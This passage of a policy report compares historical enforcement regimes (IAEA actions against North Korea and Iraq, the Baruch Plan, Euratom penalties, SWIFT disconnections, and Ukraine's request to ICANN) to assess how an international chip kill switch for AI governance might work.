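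North Korea then claimed a special status, partly in the treaty and partly out, and allowed only limited inspections to preserve what it called the continuity of safeguards. The agency replied that the safeguards agreement still applied in full. By December 1993 Blix was reporting that inspections no longer gave meaningful assurance even about the declared plants, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994). The two sides agreed on a list of inspection activities in February 1994, but in March North Korea stopped inspectors from completing those activities at its plutonium separation plant. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council again.

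In May North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without the agency's checks. Inspectors had wanted to set aside some of the fuel rods and measure them later. The measurements would have shown whether this was the reactor's original fuel, as North Korea said, or whether an earlier load had gone missing along with its plutonium. On 30 May the Security Council urged North Korea to preserve the evidence. The IAEA offered three ways of doing so, but North Korea accepted none of them, and by early June the evidence could no longer be preserved.

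On 10 June the Board suspended all the agency's non-medical aid to North Korea. China did not vote in North Korea's favour, which diplomats considered the most significant part of the result, according to *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea* (Whitaker, 1994). North Korea said the same day that it would ask the two remaining inspectors to leave, and three days later it withdrew from the IAEA. In its diplomatic note, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994), North Korea blamed the "sanctions" in the Board's resolution and called them an attack on its sovereignty and dignity.

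### Did the penalty drive North Korea out?

The timing and the note both suggest that it did. North Korea stayed in the agency through more than a year of critical resolutions, then left within three days of the first one that withdrew a benefit.

But the larger break came in March 1993, when North Korea responded to a request to visit two sites by announcing its departure from the treaty. It never fully reversed that decision. In a letter to the United Nations (1994), it described the suspension of its withdrawal as provisional and dependent on talks with the United States. By June 1994 it had also destroyed the evidence the inspectors most wanted, and Washington was drafting UN sanctions that would have hurt far more than the loss of IAEA aid. Even if the Board had not cut the aid, those sanctions might well have led to the same exit a few weeks later. The aid cut gave North Korea a grievance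 to cite and probably determined the date of its exit, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

North Korea's safeguards agreement did not depend on IAEA membership, so it remained in force after the country left the agency. After former US President Jimmy Carter met North Korea's leader, the inspectors stayed at Yongbyon. In July, though, North Korea cited its withdrawal when it refused to carry out the inspection activities agreed in February, and inspectors could not enter two fuel plants. It began to relent in September, citing progress in its talks with the United States. The IAEA had insisted that it could not accept any link between inspections and talks with another country, but in practice the inspectors' access depended on those talks.

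In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and separation plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze stopped plutonium production there for eight years, which the IAEA's earlier cut in aid had not done. It ended in 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following January.

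### Iraq: inspectors who could destroy what they found

Iraq had been running a secret bomb programme while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared plants. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq accepted these terms three days later.

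The resolution gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). UNSCOM also provided aircraft and chose undeclared sites for the IAEA to inspect. Both bodies could order forbidden items destroyed, removed or made harmless. Neither had an army, and Iraqi workers did much of the demolition while inspectors watched.

By February 1994 the IAEA had shipped out all of Iraq's known weapons-usable uranium. It oversaw the demolition of nuclear facilities with more than 50,000 square metres of floor space, including Al Atheer, the main site for designing a bomb, and disposed of roughly 2,000 pieces of equipment. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1996 it had the biological weapons plant at Al Hakam blown up.

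Iraq resisted from the beginning. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying away uranium-enrichment equipment. That September, troops kept 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents about the bomb programme. Iraq let them leave with the documents under pressure from the Security Council and the threat of American force.

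The threat was credible because coalition aircraft were still patrolling Iraq. In January 1993, after Iraq blocked UNSCOM's flights, the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraqi air defences, and American cruise missiles hit a factory linked to the nuclear programme. Iraq also could not sell its oil freely until the UN Security Council agreed that it had disarmed. Even under this pressure, Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, so the inspectors could not destroy it before then.

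### Spies in UNSCOM

UNSCOM needed intelligence to find the rest, and governments supplied it. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane. Governments also supplied most of the inspectors, who remained on their own countries' payrolls. From the mid-1990s, with American, British and Israeli help, UNSCOM listened to the radio traffic of the Iraqi units it believed were moving hidden weapons. The eavesdropping was intrusive, but it served the job the Council had given UNSCOM.

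Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had also used UNSCOM as cover for their own operations. The reports said technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders. American officials admitted to some eavesdropping but said it was meant to help the inspections. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had let anyone use it for spying. Both statements could be true, and part of the problem is that an inspection body can be used for spying without its head knowing.

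The inspections had already stopped before the disclosures. Iraq had expelled the American inspectors in November 1997 and ended all cooperation in October 1998. UNSCOM's staff left that December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and the disclosures showed that it was at least partly right, which made it very hard for UNSCOM to return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors would be UN employees. China, France and Russia, three of the five permanent members, abstained. The new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, after almost four years without UN weapons inspections. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and no longer had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.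 The inspectors had been more successful than most people believed at the time, but by then too few governments trusted the process for that success to matter.

Governments did not give the IAEA similar powers elsewhere. In the agency's published history, Fischer traces its main reform of the 1990s to Blix's analysis of what had gone wrong in Iraq. The reform, which included the Additional Protocol that the Board approved in May 1997, improved verification but did not change enforcement.

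### How far the cases support a pattern

Iran and Syria seem to weaken the claim that small penalties drive states away. Israel, North Korea and Iraq alone might suggest that claim, and also that strong powers work only on a defeated country and attract spies.

| Case | Direct measure | Did the state leave? | Did the measure change its conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1981 | The IAEA cut off aid | No, but the United States suspended its own participation in 1982 | No |
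| North Korea, 1994 | The IAEA cut off non-medical aid | Yes, three days later | No; talks with the United States did, for a time |
| Iran, 2007 | The IAEA cut back technical aid | No | No |
| Syria, 2021 | The chemical weapons organisation suspended its rights | No | Not before its government fell in 2024 |
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors destroyed or removed equipment | No, and leaving the IAEA would not have ended its obligations | Yes, though it hid part of its programmes for years |

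Only one of the four states that suffered a small penalty left, and it may have been leaving anyway. In Israel's case, an ally retaliated over a vote on credentials, not over the aid cut. The penalty failed in all four cases. But these cases somewhat understate how well small penalties work, because international bodies tend to impose them on governments that have already resisted everything else. A state that gave way at the prospect of losing aid would not appear in the table.

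These cases are also weak evidence of how a state would react to a kill switch, because North Korea lost very little by leaving the IAEA. A government that left a chip agreement would still own chips that needed somebody else's signature to run. In that respect it would be closer to Iraq, which could not escape resolution 687 by withdrawing from an agreement. But Iraq accepted its terms after a military defeat, while a government would have to install locked chips voluntarily, or at least buy them. It could refuse at that stage, and the Iraq case is no evidence that an undefeated country would agree.

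The American boycott of 1982 is a more useful warning, because a symbolic decision against one country was enough to make the agency's largest contributor stop paying, and the agency had few ways to resist. A key-holder that relied on one or two governments for its budget would face the same pressure over decisions with much larger consequences, and MIRI's draft agreement has this weakness.

Iraq gives only limited support to the idea that an inspectorate's enforcement powers attract infiltration. The IAEA could order the destruction of nuclear equipment just as UNSCOM could order the destruction of missiles, yet the IAEA suffered no scandal on the same scale. American intelligence wanted to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and UNSCOM was useful because it had people and transmitters inside the country, not because it could destroy factories. A body that knew where every advanced chip was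 and what it was computing would be worth infiltrating for its information, whether or not it could switch the chips off.

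## Nuclear authorities designed with power to punish: the Baruch Plan and Euratom

Iraq accepted inspectors who could destroy its equipment only after it had lost a war. In peacetime, governments have also considered giving a nuclear authority the power to punish. The United States proposed one to the United Nations in 1946, under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In 1957 six western European governments agreed to found Euratom, which has the power to penalise nuclear firms directly and still uses it. The results probably differed mainly because the Baruch Plan threatened governments, while Euratom's penalties fall on companies.

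### An owner instead of an inspector

The American plan began in January 1946, when a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company, chaired the group, and its best-known member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, gave their unanimous conclusion that inspecting national nuclear programmes could not make anyone safe.

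Most of the work needed for a bomb is also needed for a power station, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. One type of enrichment plant alone would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want a job looking for bad faith, and the inspectors would fall behind the engineers they were watching. Governments that suspected one another would also have a reason to start secret programmes.

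The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous work itself worldwide. It would control uranium from the mine onwards, run the plants that made material usable in bombs, and do the research on explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because anyone else who built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for.

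The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in, and Barnard and colleagues expected it to have a token UN guard at most. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and could take over the plants on theirs. The Authority would also keep stocks small and, where it could, "denature" them by treating the material to make it hard to use in a bomb.

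This arrangement would have given other countries time to respond and reduced what a violator gained, but it would not have stopped the violator. Internationally run data centres in several countries could do something similar for AI, but they would give much less warning, since a government could start using a seized data centre almost at once. A chip lock would make the seized machines useless, and denaturing was the closest the consultants could come to that in 1946.

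### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, who had advised earlier presidents, to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 countries. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests. Baruch kept most of the consultants' plan for the Authority and added penalties for violations.

His speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences:

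- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- deliberately interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Baruch wanted penalties to be "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto them. He argued there would be no time for long discussion. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

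Advocates of a chip kill switch also argue that punishment must be fast and certain, but Baruch had no mechanism to make it so. He left the penalties for negotiators to decide. Under the version the UN commission adopted in December, the Authority would have reported serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. A grave violation might also have given other states a right of self-defence. Abolishing the veto would have removed one obstacle, but states would still have had to carry out the punishment. That might have meant sanctions if the violator was a small country, but it could easily have meant war if it was the Soviet Union, and a majority of other governments could have authorised that war.

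Baruch also insisted that the system of control, including the penalties, be working before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

### The Soviet counter-proposal and the December vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) was a three-page treaty that would first have banned atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. Governments would have had to destroy their existing weapons within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

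Gromyko wanted each country to punish violators within its own borders. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records that a Dutch delegate replied with examples of earlier weapons bans that had failed. At the end of July, Gromyko explained that sanctions could also come from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have a veto. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he also said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

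The Soviet position on inspection then softened. Archive documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that its case was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. By the end of the year Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote.

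He did not accept majority voting on sanctions. So the Soviet Union was willing, at least on paper, to give up its veto over verification but not over enforcement. Baruch had said that only would-be violators wanted a veto, and Gromyko called such statements "light-minded".

On 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, was too optimistic in reporting that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left, because Gromyko was still asking for a quick ban on the weapons themselves. The plan went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it never came into force.

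The vote helps explain why the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto. Ten of the other 11 countries on the commission, including the United States, voted for the plan, and Poland abstained. If the Soviet government had accepted majority decisions on punishment, it could expect to be outvoted in any important case.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

*International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to both sides. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. The United States was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained a threat in Europe, and it would not give up its bombs without adequate controls.

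Even if Baruch had dropped the clause on the veto, the Soviet Union would still have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and run its most sensitive plants while the United States kept its bombs. The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, had already written that while all the main plants were in the United States, other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own. They expected the American lead to shrink greatly within five to 20 years but set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. He was at least partly right about the transition, though a fully working plan would have ended the monopoly.

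The order of events the Soviets proposed was no fairer. The United States would have destroyed its weapons within three months, probably before any inspectors were ready to look for a Soviet programme. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb, so Soviet secrecy protected that effort as well as national pride. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

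If Gromyko was right, no wording of the veto clause could have saved the plan. The American government was not much more committed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that by the middle of 1946 it had given up whatever hope it had in international control. The paper calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. This is probably the best explanation, but it makes the Baruch Plan weaker evidence about kill switches than it first appears. The Soviet Union refused to let a majority punish it, but it might well have refused a milder plan too.

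### Euratom's four penalties

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty creating Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957, the year the IAEA began work. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, runs Euratom's safeguards and deals directly with the firms that hold nuclear material.

Article 83 of the treaty, quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), lets the Commission penalise a firm that breaks its safeguards obligations. The penalties, from mildest to most severe, are:

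1. a warning
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
3. up to four months under an outside administrator, chosen jointly by the Commission and the government of the country concerned
4. the loss of some or all of the firm's nuclear material

The IAEA can also withdraw help, as it did from Israel and North Korea, but Euratom can go further and take away a fuel factory's uranium. This would stop the factory working, much as a targeted shutdown would stop a data centre. The Commission can order this without a vote of the member states, but if the firm refuses, national authorities have to enforce the order, whereas a chip lock would not need their help.

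A firm can appeal any of the four penalties to the Court of Justice, and the appeal suspends the penalty. The Commission or a member state can then ask the court to enforce the penalty immediately.

### The Advanced Nuclear Fuels case

In 1990 the European Commission put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German company, under administration because it had sent uranium to the United States by mistake. The company made reactor fuel at Lingen and employed about 200 people. *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (European Commission, 1990) describes what went wrong.

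On 8 May workers left a pallet outdoors near empty containers and forgot about it. It still held three boxes with about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium material. Three days later another employee loaded it onto a lorry along with 72 empty containers bound for the company's American parent. The employee in charge saw labels warning of radioactive material, assumed the containers were empty, and replaced the labels with ones marking them as empty. The uranium went by lorry to Luxembourg and by plane to Seattle. On 15 May staff at the parent company's plant in Richland, Washington, found it during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of it. Advanced Nuclear Fuels informed the Commission the next day.

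The company had exported nuclear material without giving notice and had failed to record the change in its stock. The Commission accepted that the company had been negligent and had not meant to divert anything. At the annual check, the company's records had matched its stock to within about 0.1%. But the uranium was suitable for further enrichment, and the company had not known it was missing until the Americans called. The Commission decided that a warning would be too weak and put the company under administration for four months, the longest period the treaty allows.

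The administrators could enter every office, read every document and give any instruction to managers and staff, but only for safeguards. Their job was to correct the company's internal rules and make sure people followed them, while the owners kept control of the rest of the business.

The German government agreed to the appointments on 15 August, according to the European Commission (1990). The administrators' term began on 21 August, 97 days after the company reported its mistake. That was quick compared with anything the IAEA did about Iran, but the company admitted the facts, so the Commission had little to prove.

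On 6 October, in case C-308/90, the company asked the Court of Justice to annul the penalty. It had received more than 350 deliveries of uranium from Richland since 1979 and had sent back the empty containers each time without such an error. It had already tightened its procedures, partly on the orders of the state government of Lower Saxony, and it argued that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead.

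Under the treaty, the appeal suspended the penalty, but the company told the court that it did not object to the administrators staying until the end of their term. The European Court of Justice ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the term ended. The administration had depended on the company's cooperation for the 62 days since the appeal, about half the term.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the company's case in its final judgment on 21 January 1993. The company had argued, among other things, that the Commission could not punish a breach that was already over and that the penalty was disproportionate (*Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993*, 1993). The administrators had left more than two years earlier, so a victory would have come too late to spare the company the penalty.

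The Commission has continued to use Article 83. It issued a decision against the operator of Britain's Sellafield nuclear site in 2006 (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006*, 2006) and another against a Portuguese research centre in 2021 (European Commission, *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802*, 2021).

### Why governments accepted one and refused the other

Baruch's penalties would have applied to governments, since a private company was unlikely to seize an atomic plant or build a secret bomb. He also suggested that the UN could punish individuals, as the victorious powers were then doing at Nuremberg, but no Soviet official would have worked on a bomb without Stalin's approval. Euratom's penalties apply to firms and research centres. When the Commission acted against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, West Germany lost nothing important, and its officials were already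 making the company improve.

Euratom also does not cover military installations. The Court of Justice ruled this in a case, summarised by InforMEA, in which the Commission complained that Britain had not told it about plans to dismantle a military reactor in London. France could therefore belong to Euratom while building nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb programme. Euratom's members never accepted such a requirement, which may be the most important difference between the two.

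Trust also mattered, since Euratom's six founders were military allies creating a common market. A member that lost one dispute could expect to win others, while the Soviet Union in 1946 could expect to be outvoted repeatedly. But the founders relied not only on trust, since a government could withhold its agreement to the Commission's choice of administrator. It could not, however, stop the Commission from ordering the removal of a firm's nuclear material.

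A firm that thinks the Commission has treated it unfairly can go to court, whereas Baruch's speech offered no appeal to a state accused of a violation. The consultants had suggested, though, that the Authority should have to convince a body such as the International Court before entering a suspected site. The right of appeal makes Euratom's powers easier to accept, but adding one to Baruch's plan would hardly have persuaded Stalin to accept it.

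Firms also had a commercial reason to cooperate. In 1990 the parent company applied for an American licence to export 62,000 kg of uranium, and the Euratom Supply Agency certified that Advanced Nuclear Fuels was authorised to receive it. Because the company needed such a certificate to obtain its main raw material, it had good reason to accept administrators for four months. The Baruch Plan also offered the Soviet Union an incentive, peaceful nuclear technology, but Stalin valued it less than a bomb.

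### Could the same conditions hold between the United States and China?

Relations between the United States and China are more like US-Soviet relations in 1946 than relations among Euratom's founders. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers understood each other better than the Americans and Soviets had, and that their interests conflicted less. That may help with inspections, but it is unlikely to persuade either government to let a majority of other countries switch off its data centres. MIRI's draft agreement avoids this problem by giving both the United States and China a veto.

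Private companies do most AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. An international body could therefore penalise a company without formally accusing its government. The US or Chinese government might accept a penalty on a small, careless company, but it would be much less willing to accept one on a leading domestic AI developer, because that would also weaken the country.

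An exemption for armed forces, like Euratom's, would make an agreement easier to sign. But it would leave out the military projects that Buterin considered the most dangerous, and a government could move forbidden work to a military data centre. Counting uranium at a civilian factory is useful even if the army has its own supply, but stopping civilian AI projects would achieve much less if military ones could build the same system.

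No court has the authority over the United States and China that the Court of Justice has over Euratom's members. The two governments could create a joint panel, though one with equal numbers from each side might often deadlock. The panel would also have to work much faster than the European court, hearing urgent cases within a day or so, as national courts sometimes do. If an appeal took two months, a dangerous training run might finish while the chip shutdown was suspended, or an innocent company could lose two months of work while it stayed in force.

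Access to a market is more promising, at least for other countries. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and could sell them only with locks fitted. Many buyers would accept this if they could not get advanced chips otherwise. China would be harder to persuade because it is developing its own. Such a scheme would also divide the world into countries that set the rules and countries that follow them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies this danger in clubs of technologically advanced states generally. The same review cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from mutual restraint.

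Euratom's range of penalties would be easier to copy than its politics. Most designs for chip locks go straight to the equivalent of Euratom's severest penalty, taking away a firm's uranium. Under an AI agreement, penalties could start with a warning, followed by the loss of benefits and then a few months of outside supervision at a data centre. The United States and China might each accept supervisors at a private company if they had a say in the appointments. If a company made an honest mistake, as Advanced Nuclear Fuels did, supervisors would do more good than a shutdown.

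The two governments would still have to agree on the order of events, which the Americans and Soviets never managed to do. Suppose the United States had three times as many advanced chips as China when the first locked chips went on sale, and both countries bought only locked chips from then on. In a global pause a year later, the older chips would still work, so the United States would still have about three times as many working chips. China would probably want the old chips under supervision before it accepted the locks, and the United States would want to inspect Chinese data centres before it gave up its advantage. But both countries have chips, so they could place them under supervision in matching stages. In 1946 only the United States had bombs, and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable to give up in return.

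## Network operators that can disconnect a country: SWIFT and ICANN

A network operator can disconnect a customer itself, whereas Euratom needs a national government's help to take uranium from a firm that refuses to hand it over. SWIFT, which carries messages between banks, has disconnected Iranian and Russian banks. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, refused Ukraine's 2022 request to remove Russia's domains. SWIFT's targets have since invested in substitutes, while nearly every country still relies on ICANN, though only partly because of its restraint.

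### A bank cooperative under Belgian law

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money itself. When a company in Brazil pays a supplier in Poland, the banks send each other instructions over SWIFT and adjust the accounts they hold with one another. A bank without SWIFT can still make and receive payments, but it has to send the instructions in a slower or riskier way.

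SWIFT was founded in 1973 to replace telex and now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. It is a cooperative with about 2,400 shareholders, mostly banks, which elect its 25 directors. The National Bank of Belgium leads its oversight, joined by the European Central Bank and the other central banks of the G10, a group of 11 rich countries. They mainly check that the system is secure and reliable. This oversight rests on "moral suasion", according to Vincent Versluys, an analyst at the National Bank of Belgium, writing with Goret, de Guzman and colleagues (2025). But a Belgian law passed in 2025 was due to add enforceable requirements in 2026.

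A wider forum includes the central banks of China and Russia, but it exists to share information, so Russia could not use its seat to block the disconnections of 2022.

Where SWIFT is incorporated matters more for sanctions than who owns or oversees it. SWIFT says that it has no authority to decide on sanctions and that, as a Belgian company, it must obey European Union law.

### Iran, 2012: two days to disconnect

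On 15 March 2012 the EU added one paragraph to its sanctions on Iran, prohibiting anyone from supplying "specialised financial messaging services" to the people and organisations on the sanctions list (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP*, 2012). SWIFT cut off about 30 Iranian banks two days later, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). SWIFT's chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" in the company's announcement (SWIFT, 2012). Iranian banks that were not on the list stayed connected.

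Much of the pressure for the European order came from the United States, where a Senate committee had approved a bill in February that threatened SWIFT itself with sanctions.

SWIFT carried out the EU's order in two days, whereas 322 days passed between the IAEA Board's vote to report Iran in 2006 and the first UN sanctions. But SWIFT could not make governments decide any sooner, and the EU gave its order more than five years after those sanctions. In January 2016, after the nuclear deal, the EU took many of the banks off its list and SWIFT reconnected them.

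### Iran, 2018: American pressure against European policy

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, but the EU stayed in and wanted to keep trading with Iran. Its blocking statute forbade European companies to comply with the reimposed American sanctions. Washington told SWIFT that it expected compliance and that SWIFT could otherwise face sanctions, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

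On 5 November, the day the American sanctions returned, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. Three days later the US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, praised the decision and wrote that he understood Iran's central bank would be among those suspended (Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute, *Mnuchin*, 2018). He had said beforehand that Iran could still use SWIFT for humanitarian payments, as JNS reported.

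The United States had no formal right to give SWIFT this order. But SWIFT belongs to banks, and large international banks can hardly operate without dollars. American sanctions on SWIFT or on its directors' banks would probably have hurt far more than a European fine.

SWIFT has never attributed the suspension to American sanctions. It called the step "regrettable" and said it had acted to protect the stability of the financial system. Its list of disconnections made for sanctions purposes includes 2012, 2022 and 2025 but not 2018. SWIFT may have a legal reason for this, because a European company that admitted to following the American sanctions would have admitted to breaching the blocking statute.

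A chip key-holder could face the same problem. Even if its founders put its office in a neutral country and divided the votes carefully, a government with no vote could still threaten its bank, suppliers or staff. Requiring a minimum number of key-holders to sign offers some protection if they depend on different countries, but very little if they all need dollars.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. In their account, a state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

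The United States has gained both information and control from SWIFT. DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* (2018) recounts that the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2018 the United States used its control of the dollar to direct SWIFT, even though SWIFT was legally in Europe. A key-holder that had the register needed for targeted shutdowns would offer both advantages to any government that could pressure it.

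### Russia, 2022: a list with two large gaps

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada announced that they would remove some Russian banks from SWIFT, but did not name the banks. The United States and Britain had pressed for this, while some eurozone countries hesitated because they relied on Russian energy, according to CGTN (2022). The EU named seven banks on 2 March, and SWIFT disconnected them on 12 March. One major EU member had asked for 30 days' notice, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Paypers, and Poland was among the countries that wanted a longer list.

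The list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank. Both handled payments for the oil and gas that EU countries were still buying, and member states could not agree to sanction them (Liboreiro, 2022). An EU official told Euronews (2022) that the EU could not exempt energy payments alone, because SWIFT cannot distinguish between types of payment. The EU therefore had to spare whole banks, including their business unrelated to energy. SWIFT disconnected more Russian banks, including Sberbank, in June 2022, and others in 2025.

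| Disconnection | Who decided | Who pressed for it | How fast | What stayed connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012 | The EU | The United States | Two days after the EU's decision | Banks not on the EU's list |
| Iran, 2018 | SWIFT, under threat of American sanctions | The United States, against EU policy | Announced the day American sanctions returned | Humanitarian payments |
| Russia, March 2022 | The EU | The United States, Britain and some EU members | Ten days after the EU named the banks | Sberbank, Gazprombank and other unlisted banks |

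Buterin predicted that governments would make exceptions to any shutdown that allowed them, and the 2022 list of Russian banks cut off from SWIFT is an example. Cutting off only some banks made the disconnection acceptable to the countries imposing it, but it also let them spare the two they most needed. A council that could choose which data centres to stop would be tempted to do the same. It would also have trouble telling a hospital's computing from a forbidden training run on the same chips, much as SWIFT could not separate gas payments from other payments.

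### What Russia and China built instead

Russia's central bank created its own messaging system, SPFS, in response to the sanctions of 2014, when European politicians first discussed removing Russia from SWIFT. Russia therefore had a substitute running years before any of its banks were disconnected.

But SPFS has remained small. It had 573 participants in mid-2026, down from 584 in 2024, and its traffic fell by 11% in 2025, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). The central bank attributes the drop to several large banks that temporarily moved to another of its systems. Foreign pressure may partly explain why SPFS has struggled to attract members. In 2024 the EU forbade its banks outside Russia to use SPFS, and the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it might treat joining as a "red flag". In October 2026 Russia was still urging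 African countries to adopt SPFS and other alternatives (Interfax, *РФ призвала Африку переходить к альтернативным механизмам передачи фининформации*, 2026).

Promsvyazbank, one of the seven banks disconnected from SWIFT in March 2022, promotes a payment network called A7. Its head claimed in Sputnik's *揺らぐグローバル決済システム その陰で、代替システムは独自の市場へと変化* (2026) that A7 had about 15,000 corporate users and handled up to 2,000 payments a day. Even if this Russian state outlet's figures are right, A7 is tiny compared with SWIFT, which was already carrying about 26 million messages a day in 2018.

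China's Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is a much more serious alternative. China's central bank launched it in 2015 to clear and settle payments in yuan. In 2024 it processed 175 trillion yuan (about $24.6 trillion), 43% more than the year before (Caixin Global, 2025). At the end of August 2026 it had 1,853 participants, and nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions were using it, according to Economic Daily's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026).

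Those totals make CIPS look more independent of SWIFT than it is. Only 211 of the 1,853 participants are direct, and only direct participants can send CIPS's own messages. FXC Intelligence (2026) notes that CIPS still relies on SWIFT to send financial messages. That dependence is shrinking, though. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* reports that the number of direct participants has risen from 139 to 193 since 2024, and concludes that many messages that once went through SWIFT now go through CIPS. Yuan payments are still a tiny share of the world total.

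Sanctions did not cause all of this growth. China wanted wider use of the yuan anyway, and Zhou (2026), in *Cross-border payment system gains more ground on surging global demand*, reports that multinational companies use CIPS to reduce their currency risk. SPFS is a clearer case of a substitute that sanctions created, but it has been less successful than CIPS. Most banks have stayed with SWIFT because the banks they deal with use it.

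### Ukraine's request to ICANN

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit in California. When someone visits a website ending in .ru, their computer has to find the servers that keep track of .ru names. A master list called the root zone contains the addresses of those servers, along with those for .com, .fr and every other ending. ICANN processes changes to the list, and the American company Verisign publishes it.

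Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domain endings .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily. Fedorov (2022) also asked it to help cancel the certificates browsers use to confirm that those sites are genuine, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that Russian websites were spreading the propaganda that had made the war possible. He planned to ask RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in the region, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

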